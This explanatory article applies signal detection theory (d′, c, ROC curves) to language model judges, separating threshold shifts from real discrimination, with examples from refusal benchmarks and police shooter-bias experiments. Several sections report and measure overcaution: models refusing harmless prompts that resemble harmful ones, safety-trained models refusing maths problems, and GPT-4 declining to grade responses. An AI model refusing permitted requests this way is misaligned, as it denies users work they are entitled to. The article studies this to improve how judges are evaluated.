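# Separating response bias from discrimination ability in language model judges

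## What do d′ and c say about a language model judge?

A language model judge is a language model that scores or classifies texts by a stated rule, such as whether an answer contains a factual error, whether a reply gives harmful advice, or which of two essays is better. Signal detection theory, a statistical method developed decades ago for human observers, is used to study yes-or-no judgments made from imperfect evidence. It describes a judge with two numbers. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the judge tells texts that have a property from texts that lack it, and c measures how readily the judge answers "present" in general. The method suits language models because a model that has learned to avoid certain subjects may flag a text for its subject when the question was about something else.

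Language model judges became common because human graders are slow and expensive. In an early systematic test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. Laboratories now use judges to score models on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. A judge's score can also serve as the reward in training, which pushes the new model toward whatever the judge scores highly. Companies also use judges as moderators that block messages or replies. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that judges have been adopted faster than they have been checked. Most of the checks they found test reliability, meaning whether a judge gives consistent answers, and fewer test validity, meaning whether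 it measures what its users want measured. A judge that flags every text about explosives is consistent, even if its users want it to flag only the dangerous ones.

Many judges are general-purpose chat models, which developers usually train to decline or avoid harmful requests. This safety training can also make them refuse harmless ones. In *SARSteer*, a study of models that take spoken questions, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful questions into innocent ones with similar wording. For example, a request for help in faking a bank statement became a question about obtaining an official one. One model, Qwen2-Audio, refused 62% of the harmful questions and 21.6% of the innocent ones. A model that refuses questions because of their wording might also condemn texts because of their wording when used as a judge.

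### Three explanations of a flag

Suppose an editor asks a judge whether passages from a biology textbook contain factual errors, and the judge flags a passage about a dangerous virus. The judge may have found an error by the same standard it applies to passages on photosynthesis, which is plain detection. It may instead have a topic-dependent threshold, meaning that it can tell sound passages about viruses from faulty ones but needs less evidence to answer "error" than it does on other topics. Or it may have given a topic-driven verdict, meaning that it would have flagged any passage about the virus, so its answer carries no information about errors.

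The editor sees the same flag in each case but should respond differently. Plain detection needs no repair. If the judge's threshold depends on the topic, the detector works, but its cut-off may need moving. If the topic drives the verdict, moving the cut-off won't help, because the judge has no underlying ability to discriminate.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe an old finding that people have higher apparent thresholds for perceiving swear words than neutral material. One explanation, somewhat Freudian, is that the mind protects itself by perceiving offensive words less well. Another is that people wait until they are sure before reporting a swear word, because they don't expect one in a laboratory and would be embarrassed to report one that wasn't there. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter has to measure people's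 ability to perceive the words separately from their readiness to report them. The concern about safety-trained judges is that they report too much on sensitive subjects, whereas the people in these experiments reported too little, but the measurement problem is the same.

### Building the model

The theory first reduces everything the observer notices to a single number, the strength of the evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears possible footsteps, sees a possible outline, and has to decide whether a person is coming. These cues combine into one number, which tends to be high when somebody is there and low when nobody is. For a judge looking for factual errors, the number is how much a passage looks like it contains one. We don't need to find this number inside the model, because we can infer what the theory requires from the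 model's verdicts.

The strength of the evidence varies from text to text. Some errors are glaring and others are subtle, and some correct passages contain a claim that sounds odd but is true. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from texts that lack the property follows a bell curve, and the evidence from texts that have it follows a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves usually overlap, and no rule can avoid mistakes in the overlap.

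The judge then needs a threshold, called the criterion in psychology. The judge outputs "present" above the threshold and "absent" below it. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge says "present" | Judge says "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Text has the property | Hit | Miss |
| Text lacks the property | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is how often the judge flags a text that has the property, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is how often it flags a text that doesn't. These two rates contain all the information in the table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA. Neither rate is much use alone; for example, a judge can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

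To get from the rates back to the curves, the theory uses z-scores. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has p of the curve's area to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Now put the curve for texts without the property at mean 0 with standard deviation 1, put the other curve's mean at d′, and place the threshold at a point t. The false-alarm rate is the area of the left-hand curve beyond t, which makes z(FA) = −t. The hit rate is the area of the right-hand curve beyond t, which makes z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes t:

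d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Adding them gives d′ − 2t, and multiplying by −½ turns this into t − d′/2, the distance from the threshold to the point midway between the two curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

At c = 0, the judge misses texts with the property at the same rate as it raises false alarms on texts without it. A negative c means the threshold is left of the midpoint and the judge says "present" readily, while a positive c means the judge is reluctant to say it. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with the curves 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold 0.5 standard deviations above the mean of the left-hand curve. About 93% of the right-hand curve and 31% of the left-hand curve lie beyond the threshold. The z-scores of these proportions are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0, the distance between the curves, and c is −0.5, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint.

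Conventions for c vary. Landy measures the threshold from the mean of the no-signal curve, so in the same example his c would be +0.5, and some papers leave out the minus sign. The best threshold depends on how common the property is and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so c = 0 does not mean the threshold is correct.

The mathematics grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a trace on a screen was an aircraft or noise. It reached its developed form in 1954. Psychologists applied it to psychophysics, the measurement of the senses, and David Green and John Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard reference.

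d′ has no usable value when a judge flags every text with the property, or none without it, because the z-scores of 1 and 0 are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, so that each row total rises by 1, and computes the rates from those. If a judge flags 20 of 20 faulty passages and 4 of 20 sound ones, the corrected hit rate is 20.5/21, or .976, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 4.5/21, or .214, which gives a d′ of 2.77. With ten times as many passages and the same raw rates, 200 of 200 and 40 of 200, d′ is about 3.6. When the hit rate is perfect, d′ therefore depends partly on the size of the test set.

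Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations with 20 to 400 trials to compare the log-linear correction with a common alternative that adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and when its average estimates of d′ were off, they were always too low. He recommends it partly because it treats all data alike, whether or not an extreme rate occurs. The bias grew quickly as the hit and false-alarm rates both approached 100%. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of .95 and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average estimate of only 0.56. A small test can therefore make a judge that flags nearly everything on some topic look less able than it is.

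d′ and c also assume that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate cannot test either assumption, because two unknowns can always be fitted to two observed numbers. Testing them requires graded answers, which can be used to draw an ROC curve, a plot of hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, did this for three language models over 168,000 trials of factual discrimination and found unequal widths in all three, with one curve nearly twice as wide as the other in the most extreme case. When the widths differ, d′ changes somewhat with the threshold even though the overlap of the curves stays the same, so small differences in d′ between judges with very different thresholds deserve little weight.

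### Two judges with the same accuracy

A common summary of a judge is its balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate. The two judges below both have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

| | H | FA | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | .80 | .20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Judge B | .95 | .35 | 80% | 2.03 | −0.63 |

For Judge A, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84, so the difference is 1.68 and the average is zero. For Judge B, the z-scores are 1.64 and −0.39. Judge B discriminates better and has the lower threshold, although the two judges have the same balanced accuracy. If Judge A lowered its threshold until it flagged 35% of sound texts, as Judge B does, the equal-variance model predicts that it would catch 90% of the faulty ones, compared with Judge B's 95%. If Judge B moved its threshold to the midpoint, its balanced accuracy would rise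 to about 84%.

The same arithmetic shows how the three explanations of a flag come apart. Imagine three judges that all manage a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 on ordinary subjects, and suppose that on a sensitive topic they behave as follows. (The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that half the texts contain an error.)

| On the sensitive topic | H | FA | d′ | c | Chance that a flagged text has an error |
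|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detection | .84 | .16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Topic-dependent threshold | .96 | .42 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 70% |
| Topic-driven verdict | .90 | .90 | 0 | −1.28 | 50% |

The hit rates are all high, so they can't show which judge is better. A test set of only faulty texts, which is easy to assemble when looking for failures, would even rank the useless judge above the sound one. The false-alarm rates distinguish the judges, so the test needs sound texts on the sensitive topic as well as faulty ones.

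The refusal figures from Lin and colleagues show a threshold moving. Refusing a question is different from judging a text, but one can treat a refusal as the verdict "harmful" and compute d′ and c from the 250 harmful questions and their 250 innocent counterparts. Without a protective prompt, Qwen2-Audio had a d′ of 1.09 and a c of +0.24. The researchers then tried two prompts, adapted from work on image models, that tell the model to refuse dangerous requests. With AdaShield, the model refused 75.6% of harmful questions and 36% of innocent ones, for a d′ of 1.05 and a c of −0.17. With FSD, it refused 90% and 63.6%, for a d′ of 0.93 and a c of −0.81. FSD therefore moved the threshold by about one standard deviation, while d′ fell by 0.16, roughly the size of the sampling error with this many questions. The balanced score that the researchers report fell from 70.2% to 63.2% under FSD, which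 seems to reflect mostly a change of threshold rather than a loss of ability, though users had good reason to mind the extra refusals either way.

### A published check of a judge, recomputed

Lin and colleagues also checked the language model judge they used to count how often their audio models complied with harmful requests. The judge was a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgments to recognise unsafe compliance. Lin and colleagues drew 500 responses from five audio models, with and without their own defence, including some produced by deliberate attacks. Human annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe without knowing the judge's label, which model had produced the response or whether the defence was on.

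| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Humans: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |

The paper summarizes this as 90.8% agreement and a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.811, with about 14 false alarms for every miss. That ratio overstates the judge's bias toward calling responses unsafe, because there were more safe responses than unsafe ones. The judge raised false alarms on 13.7% of safe responses and missed 1.6% of unsafe ones, a ratio of about 8.5 to 1.

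With the log-linear correction, the hit rate is 183.5/187, or .981, and the false-alarm rate is 43.5/315, or .138. The z-scores are 2.08 and −1.09, which give a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about −0.5. The judge therefore separates the two kinds of response very well and leans toward "unsafe". The paper calls this lean conservative, meaning cautious. Writers on signal detection call it liberal, because the judge readily reports that a signal is present, and the conflicting terms often cause confusion.

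The false-alarm rate is based on 43 cases and is fairly steady. The hit rate is less certain because it depends on only three misses. With one miss, d′ would have been 3.5 and c −0.66; with six, they would have been 2.9 and −0.36. The judge leans toward "unsafe" with any of these counts, but the size of the lean is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues read all 43 false alarms and found the same pattern in each. The audio model begins with a clear refusal, then discusses something related but harmless, such as why the request is dangerous or what a lawful alternative would be. They attribute the false alarms to "surface-level topic cues", meaning that the judge reacts to the topic and misses the refusal.

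This may well be right, but the table cannot establish it. The judge probably doesn't go by topic alone, since it cleared 271 safe responses to harmful requests. But it may have cleared many of them only because a bare "I can't help with that" barely mentions the subject. It would help to know how many of the 271 also discussed the subject after refusing. If hardly any did, topic cues are a good explanation, but if many did, something else must distinguish the 43. The judge may, for example, have learned to treat any substantial text after a refusal as compliance, whatever its topic, because models sometimes refuse in the opening line and then comply. Safety training is a doubtful explanation in any case, because the judge was a specialist fine-tuned to copy human labels, and its threshold may come from that fine-tuning.

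### Where the noise comes from

In the original experiments, much of the spread in the bell curves came from inside the observer, because a person's nerves respond differently each time the same faint tone is played. Landy distinguishes this internal randomness from external randomness, such as the changing density of the fog. For a language model judge, the spread is almost entirely external. When the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words) is at or near zero, the judge nearly always gives the same verdict on the same passage under the same prompt. The remaining spread comes from differences between passages, since some faulty passages look faultier than others.

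For a human listener, d′ partly describes hearing, but for a near-deterministic judge it describes how far apart two collections of texts lie in the judge's evidence, relative to how varied each collection is. If the average gap between faulty and sound passages is 2 units and each collection has a standard deviation of 1 unit, d′ is 2. A more mixed batch with the same average gap and a standard deviation of 2 units gives a d′ of 1, though the judge hasn't changed. A d′ therefore belongs to a judge and an item set together, and comparing two judges fairly means giving them the same items. Running each text ten times adds little information, because the judge gives nearly the same answer each time and the sample still contains only 314 safe responses.

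The threshold also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written, and the researchers varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. So a value of c describes a judge under a particular set of instructions.

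The *SARSteer* results show how much a judge's false-alarm rate can depend on the items. In the 500-response check, the judge had a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. On a spoken version of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the same judge flagged none of the responses from the model Kimi-Audio, even with no defence in place, so its false-alarm rate was zero. Presumably the AdvBench responses included few refusals with explanations, the kind of response the judge had wrongly flagged in the check.

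Lin and colleagues describe the 43 false alarms as systematic bias rather than random noise, though the distinction is less sharp for a near-deterministic judge, which will repeat any error on the same text. Their more useful finding is that the errors all fall on refusals with an explanation attached, which casts doubt on the assumption that safe responses form a single bell curve. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 314 safe responses were explained refusals and the other 214 were bare refusals. Compared with the same 186 unsafe responses, the explained refusals would give a d′ of 2.26 and a c of −0.95, while the bare refusals would give a d′ of 4.91 and a c of +0.37. The pooled c of −0.5 would then describe the judge's behaviour on neither kind of response, and a test set with more bare refusals would have made the judge look both better at discriminating and less prone to flag.

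## Can a judge earn a high d′ by reading only the topic?

A judge can earn a high d′ by reading only the topic if topic predicts the label in the test set. d′ measures how well a judge's answers separate two groups of texts, regardless of which difference between the groups the judge relies on. Suppose most passages labelled "faulty" are about viruses and explosives, and most labelled "sound" are about photosynthesis. A judge can then separate them by topic without finding any errors.

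Take a judge that answers "error" on 90% of texts on sensitive topics and 10% of texts on neutral ones, whatever the texts say. In the test set, 80% of the faulty texts and 20% of the sound texts are on sensitive topics. The rates are then:

H = (.80 × .90) + (.20 × .10) = .74

FA = (.20 × .90) + (.80 × .10) = .26

The z-scores are 0.64 and −0.64, which gives a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0. With these values the judge looks passable and unbiased, but its d′ is 0 on the sensitive topics and 0 on the neutral ones. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both .90 on the sensitive topics and both .10 on the neutral topics.

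A little algebra shows where the 1.29 came from. Let s₁ be the share of faulty texts that are on sensitive topics and s₀ the share of sound texts that are. Let p and q be the rates at which the judge flags sensitive and neutral texts. Then H = q + s₁(p − q) and FA = q + s₀(p − q), so

H − FA = (s₁ − s₀)(p − q)

The factor (p − q) describes the judge's reaction to the topic, and (s₁ − s₀) describes the test set. With the same judge and different test sets, d′ can be almost anything:

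| Faulty texts on sensitive topics | Sound texts on sensitive topics | H | FA | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | .58 | .42 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | .74 | .26 | 1.29 |
| 95% | 5% | .86 | .14 | 2.16 |
| 100% | 0% | .90 | .10 | 2.56 |

Lopsided test sets are easy to make by accident, because people tend to collect harmful and harmless texts from different places. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes, which are small classifiers trained here to tell malicious requests from harmless ones using a language model's internal activations. The usual test combines malicious prompts from a collection such as AdvBench with everyday instructions from one such as Alpaca, and on such tests the probes were over 98% accurate. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The researchers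 then had GPT-4o turn the malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly.

The accuracy of one probe, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, fell from 99.0% on the original prompts to 24.4% on the harmless rewrites. If its few original errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, its d′ on the usual test was about 4.7. Using the rewritten prompts as the harmless set raises the false-alarm rate to 75.6% and cuts d′ to about 1.6. That is more discrimination than an accuracy of 24% suggests, although a hit rate so close to 100% makes the exact value unreliable. The probe was also responding to more than topic. Its accuracy recovered to 82.7% when the researchers reworded the harmless prompts again, keeping the content but changing the sentence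 form.

### When pooling hides a real ability

Mixing topics can also lower a good judge's measured d′. Suppose a judge has a true d′ of 2 on every topic, but its threshold for flagging a text is slightly high on neutral topics and very low on sensitive ones. The test set has equal numbers of faulty and sound texts on each topic.

| | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topics | .69 | .07 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
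| Sensitive topics | .98 | .50 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Pooled | .83 | .28 | 1.54 | −0.20 |

Pooling lowers d′ because the judge's threshold moves between topics. If we measure the evidence from the threshold, both curves sit 1.5 standard deviations further right on sensitive topics than on neutral ones. Pooling the topics therefore widens each curve's standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, while the gap between the curves stays at 2. This gives a d′ of about 2/1.25 = 1.6, close to the 1.54 in the table (the pooled curves are no longer exact bell curves). The pooled c is also misleading, because −0.20 looks like a slight bias even though the judge flags half of all sound texts on sensitive topics.

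If sensitive topics are also unevenly split between faulty and sound texts, pooled d′ can be too high or too low. With 80% of the faulty texts and 20% of the sound ones on sensitive topics, this judge's pooled d′ is 2.43, which overstates its true ability. With those shares reversed, it is 0.89. The reversed split is plausible, because someone worried about over-flagging might collect alarming-looking but sound texts and take the faulty ones from ordinary subjects.

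### Crossing the topic with the property

In a crossed design, every topic appears equally often with and without the property. Then s₁ equals s₀, and a judge that considers only the topic gets H − FA = 0, however strongly it reacts to the topic. Crossing stops the topic from inflating d′, but it doesn't prevent the loss from pooling topics, since the set that gave 1.54 was already crossed. So d′ and c must also be computed separately for each topic.

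Computing them by topic is possible on an uncrossed set, but it often leaves too few texts where they matter most. With 100 faulty and 100 sound texts divided 95/5, as in the table above, the false-alarm rate on sensitive topics would be based on only five sound texts.

"Sensitive" is also a coarse label. In a set of passages on viruses, the faulty ones might mostly concern engineered strains and the sound ones vaccines, and the same formula would then apply to these subtopics. An experimenter can include both faulty and sound passages on each subtopic, but will never list every feature that a judge might use.

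Matched pairs prevent a judge from earning a high d′ by reading only the topic. The two texts in each pair are alike in subject, wording and length, except for the edit that adds or removes the fault. Let b be the share of pairs in which the judge flags both texts, x the share in which it flags only the faulty one, and y the share in which it flags only the sound one. Then the hit rate is H = b + x and the false-alarm rate is FA = b + y, so b cancels and H − FA = x − y. A judge that reacts only to what the two texts have in common gets a d′ of 0, even if the experimenter never thought of the feature it reacted to. The judge can still tell the texts apart without detecting the fault if the edit leaves another cue, for instance if every faulty version is longer.

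Developers have used the same idea in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard model, a classifier that screens users' requests before they reach a chatbot. For every harmful subcategory in its rules, the developers generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the model couldn't succeed by learning keywords. They trace the method to research on "contrast sets", which are test items changed just enough to change the right answer. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller version of the model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These scores are good, but only a benchmark with matched pairs can show whether the model still relies on keywords.

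### The shooter experiments

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, the social psychologists Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) used a crossed design to study how race affects decisions to shoot. Students played a video game in which a man appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, and they had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The man's race corresponds to the topic and the gun to the property. Ten Black and ten white men each posed twice with a gun and twice with a can, camera, phone or wallet, which gave 20 trials for each combination of race and object. If all the armed men had been Black and all the unarmed men white, a player could have got a perfect score by looking only at race.

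In one version the players had 630 milliseconds to respond, which was short enough to cause plenty of mistakes.

| Men in the pictures | Armed men not shot | Unarmed men shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 12% | 2.47 | +0.03 |
| Black | 7% | 16% | 2.48 | −0.24 |

The players told guns from harmless objects equally well whether or not the man was Black, but they had a lower threshold for shooting Black men. A topic-dependent threshold produces the same pattern. From the false-alarm rate alone, we would have concluded that players saw less accurately when the man was Black, and from the miss rate alone, we would have concluded the opposite.

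With a deadline of 850 milliseconds, players made few errors and the difference in c shrank from 0.27 to 0.08. The bias then appeared mainly in reaction times. Players were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and slower to clear unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. A language model judge that answers only yes or no has no reaction time to examine, so a test made of easy texts could miss such a bias.

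Individual pictures affected the results even in this careful design. More than 90% of players shot one unarmed Black man, and another target had a stripe on his shorts that could pass for a gun. Correll and colleagues left out six such pictures. When they put them back, the higher rate of shooting unarmed Black men was no longer statistically significant, though their other results held. An odd text can distort the results from a small crossed set in the same way.

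A crossed design can also detect a change in discrimination. Greenwald, Oakes and Hoffman (2003), in *Targets of discrimination*, ran a similar game with 106 students. Players had more difficulty telling guns from harmless objects when Black men held them, and they were also readier to treat whatever a Black man held as a gun. The two effects were about the same size. Players in this game had to use race to tell criminals from fellow police officers, whereas players in the earlier game could ignore it, which may explain why the results differed.

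*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) later compared police officers with the public. For 127 Denver residents, c was −0.09 for Black targets and −0.03 for white ones, and d′ was also slightly lower for Black targets, at 3.12 against 3.24. For 113 officers from around the United States, neither measure differed noticeably by the target's race. Correll and colleagues conclude that training may help officers keep race out of the final decision. The evidence that officers and residents differ is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because a test of whether the shift in c differed across all the groups was not significant. The general finding of a lower threshold for Black targets is better supported. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies that used this kind of task, and Mekawi said in an interview carried by WRVO (2015) that people were more "trigger-happy"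 with Black targets.

### Safe prompts with unsafe twins

The best-known early use of this logic for language models is a test of refusals, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Most safety tests at the time contained only unsafe prompts. *XSTest* includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). They cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violence in video games. A model that never refuses would get a perfect score on safe prompts alone, so the researchers also made small edits to produce 200 clearly unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person.

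The researchers read the responses by hand. In the d′ and c values below, a refusal again counts as the verdict "unsafe", as it does in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). Only full refusals count, and the values include the log-linear correction.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% | 2.74 | −1.06 |
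| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% | 2.99 | −0.42 |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.61 | +1.52 |
| Mistral-7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.44 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.43 | −0.21 |

Röttger and colleagues blame the refusals of safe prompts on "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to particular words. If the models had responded only to the words that a safe prompt shares with its unsafe twin, they would have treated both alike and d′ would be near 0. Even Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions its developers supplied) had an overall d′ far above 0. It refused safe prompts mainly because its threshold for refusal was very low.

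However, d′ differs greatly between types of prompt. With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that a context makes safe, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, and partly refused the other one. It fully refused all but one of the 200 unsafe prompts, so it must have fully refused at least 24 of the 25 unsafe counterparts to these questions. The d′ for this type is therefore between 0 and 0.5. For words with two meanings, where it fully refused 7 of 25 safe prompts, d′ is at least 2.1. The model's overall d′ was 2.74, even though its refusals on one type of prompt came close to depending only on the topic.

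With 25 prompts on each side and nearly all of them refused, though, an extremely low threshold is hard to distinguish from no discrimination. The wording of the refusals suggests that the model detected the context. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't give such instructions "whether in a video game or in real life".

Röttger and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as an automatic grader of the responses. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the unsafe responses from Mistral-7B, apparently because of its own safety training. The researchers counted these as cases where Mistral had complied.

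### How safety training could tie verdicts to topics

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this also leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Training a model to give a certain response to one prompt also makes that response more likely for other prompts. The increase is roughly proportional to the prompts' similarity, meaning how much the same small changes to the model's parameters alter its output on both. Teaching a model to refuse to help someone "terminate" people they dislike may therefore also teach it to refuse a manager who asks about eliminating jobs.

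The researchers measured this similarity on small samples of prompts. It was high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that only seem toxic, and it stayed high throughout safety training. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. As training went on, the models refused more of both kinds of prompt, and by the end they refused over 20% of the seemingly toxic ones.

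This correlation could have other causes, so their attempt to break the link is more informative. Before the usual safety training, they added a stage called contrastive refinement, which pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut refusals on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that seem toxic, from 66% to 29%. The share of safe responses to toxic prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. If we treat refusals on OR-Bench as false alarms and safe responses to toxic prompts as hits, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.1. When they instead added that stage's harmless prompts directly to the safety training, refusals on OR-Bench fell only to 47%.

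These d′ values are rough because the toxic and harmless prompts came from different collections, a weakness that a crossed set avoids. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models now used as judges. Still, the experiment supports the idea that similarity causes some of the over-refusal. It also suggests that a topic-driven verdict is the extreme case. If a model represents harmful and harmless texts on a topic almost identically, training will move its responses to both together.

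In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from such prompts, so that breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became retrieving documents from it legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 4% of these cleaned prompts at first. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary examples, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of paraphrases that kept less of the original wording. The lower rate for paraphrases is what one would expect if the model had learned to refuse particular cues. But in the main comparison, the same model also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems after this kind of training. Maths problems share few cues with harmful prompts, so the model also seems to have become more likely to refuse in general.

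The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the same harmful prompts with different replies. Llama-3.1-8B failed to comply with 61% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on a stock apology followed by a reason, and with 29% when trained on the reason alone. Both versions complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful prompts, though on another harmful set removing the apology raised compliance from 2% to 6%. A reason often gives the model information about what made a prompt harmful, but an apology that is the same for every harmful prompt does not. So two models can be trained on the same sensitive topics and still differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

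All of these experiments measured refusals, and training that makes "I can't help with that" more likely on a topic does not necessarily make "this passage contains an error" more likely. The effect seems most likely to carry over when the property being judged is harmfulness, because calling a request harmful is close in meaning to refusing it. The connection is much less obvious for factual errors, and only tests on judges can show whether it exists.

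## What do rating scales and ROC curves add to a yes-or-no verdict?

A judge that flags every text on a topic gives the same yes-or-no verdicts whether its threshold is extremely low or it cannot discriminate at all. Ratings can distinguish these cases. Suppose a judge answers "error" to 25 faulty and 25 sound passages about viruses. An experimenter then asks it to rate each passage from 1 (surely sound) to 5 (surely faulty). Twenty-one of the faulty passages and four of the sound ones get a 5, and all the rest get a 4. If only a 5 counts as "error", the hit rate is .84 and the false-alarm rate is .16, which gives a d′ of about 2. The judge could discriminate between faulty and sound passages, but its threshold for answering "error" was too low for the yes-or-no verdicts to show it.

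A five-point scale has four places to draw the line between "error" and "no error", and each gives its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. For example, a judge might rate 100 faulty passages and give 43 of them a 5, 20 a 4, 17 a 3, 11 a 2 and 9 a 1. For 100 sound passages, its counts might be 4, 12, 24, 29 and 31, from 5 down to 1.

| Ratings that count as "error" | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
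| 5 only | .43 | .04 | −0.18 | −1.75 | 1.57 |
| 4 and 5 | .63 | .16 | 0.33 | −0.99 | 1.33 |
| 3 to 5 | .80 | .40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 |
| 2 to 5 | .91 | .69 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

We draw the ROC curve by plotting H against FA for the four rows and adding the two corners where the judge flags nothing or everything. If a judge can't discriminate, its curve follows the diagonal, because the judge flags faulty and sound passages equally often at every threshold. The better a judge discriminates, the further its curve bows toward the top left.

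The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and .5 for a useless one. Joining the points above with straight lines gives an AUC of .79. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it is valid whether or not the evidence follows bell curves. If the evidence does follow two bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. A d′ of 2 then corresponds to an AUC of .92.

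To test whether topic affects a judge, an experimenter can draw one ROC curve for the sensitive topic and another for neutral topics. If the only difference is that the judge has a lower threshold for giving high ratings on the sensitive topic, the two curves coincide, but the point for each rating lies further up and to the right on that topic. The AUC is then the same for both, so the experimenter needs c, or the points themselves, to see the shift. If the judge discriminates less well on the sensitive topic, that topic's curve is lower, and if the verdict depends only on the topic, the curve lies on the diagonal.

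### When the two curves differ in width

The last column of the table gives four values of d′ for the same judge, from 1.57 down to 0.84. They differ because the curve for faulty passages is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for sound ones.

A plot of z(H) against z(FA), called a z-ROC, makes the unequal widths visible. Put the curve for sound passages at mean 0 with standard deviation 1, and the curve for faulty passages at mean μ with standard deviation σ. For a threshold t, z(FA) is −t, as before, and z(H) is (μ − t)/σ. Replacing t gives

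z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA)

This is a straight line with slope s = 1/σ. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means the faulty passages vary more. In the table, μ and σ are both 1.5, so the slope is .67 and the line crosses the vertical axis at 1.

The measure d_a allows for the difference in width:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

This is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. All four rows of the table give a d_a of about 1.2. If both curves are bell-shaped, AUC = Φ(d_a/√2), which is .80 here. The straight-line estimate was slightly lower because straight lines between the points run below the ROC curve.

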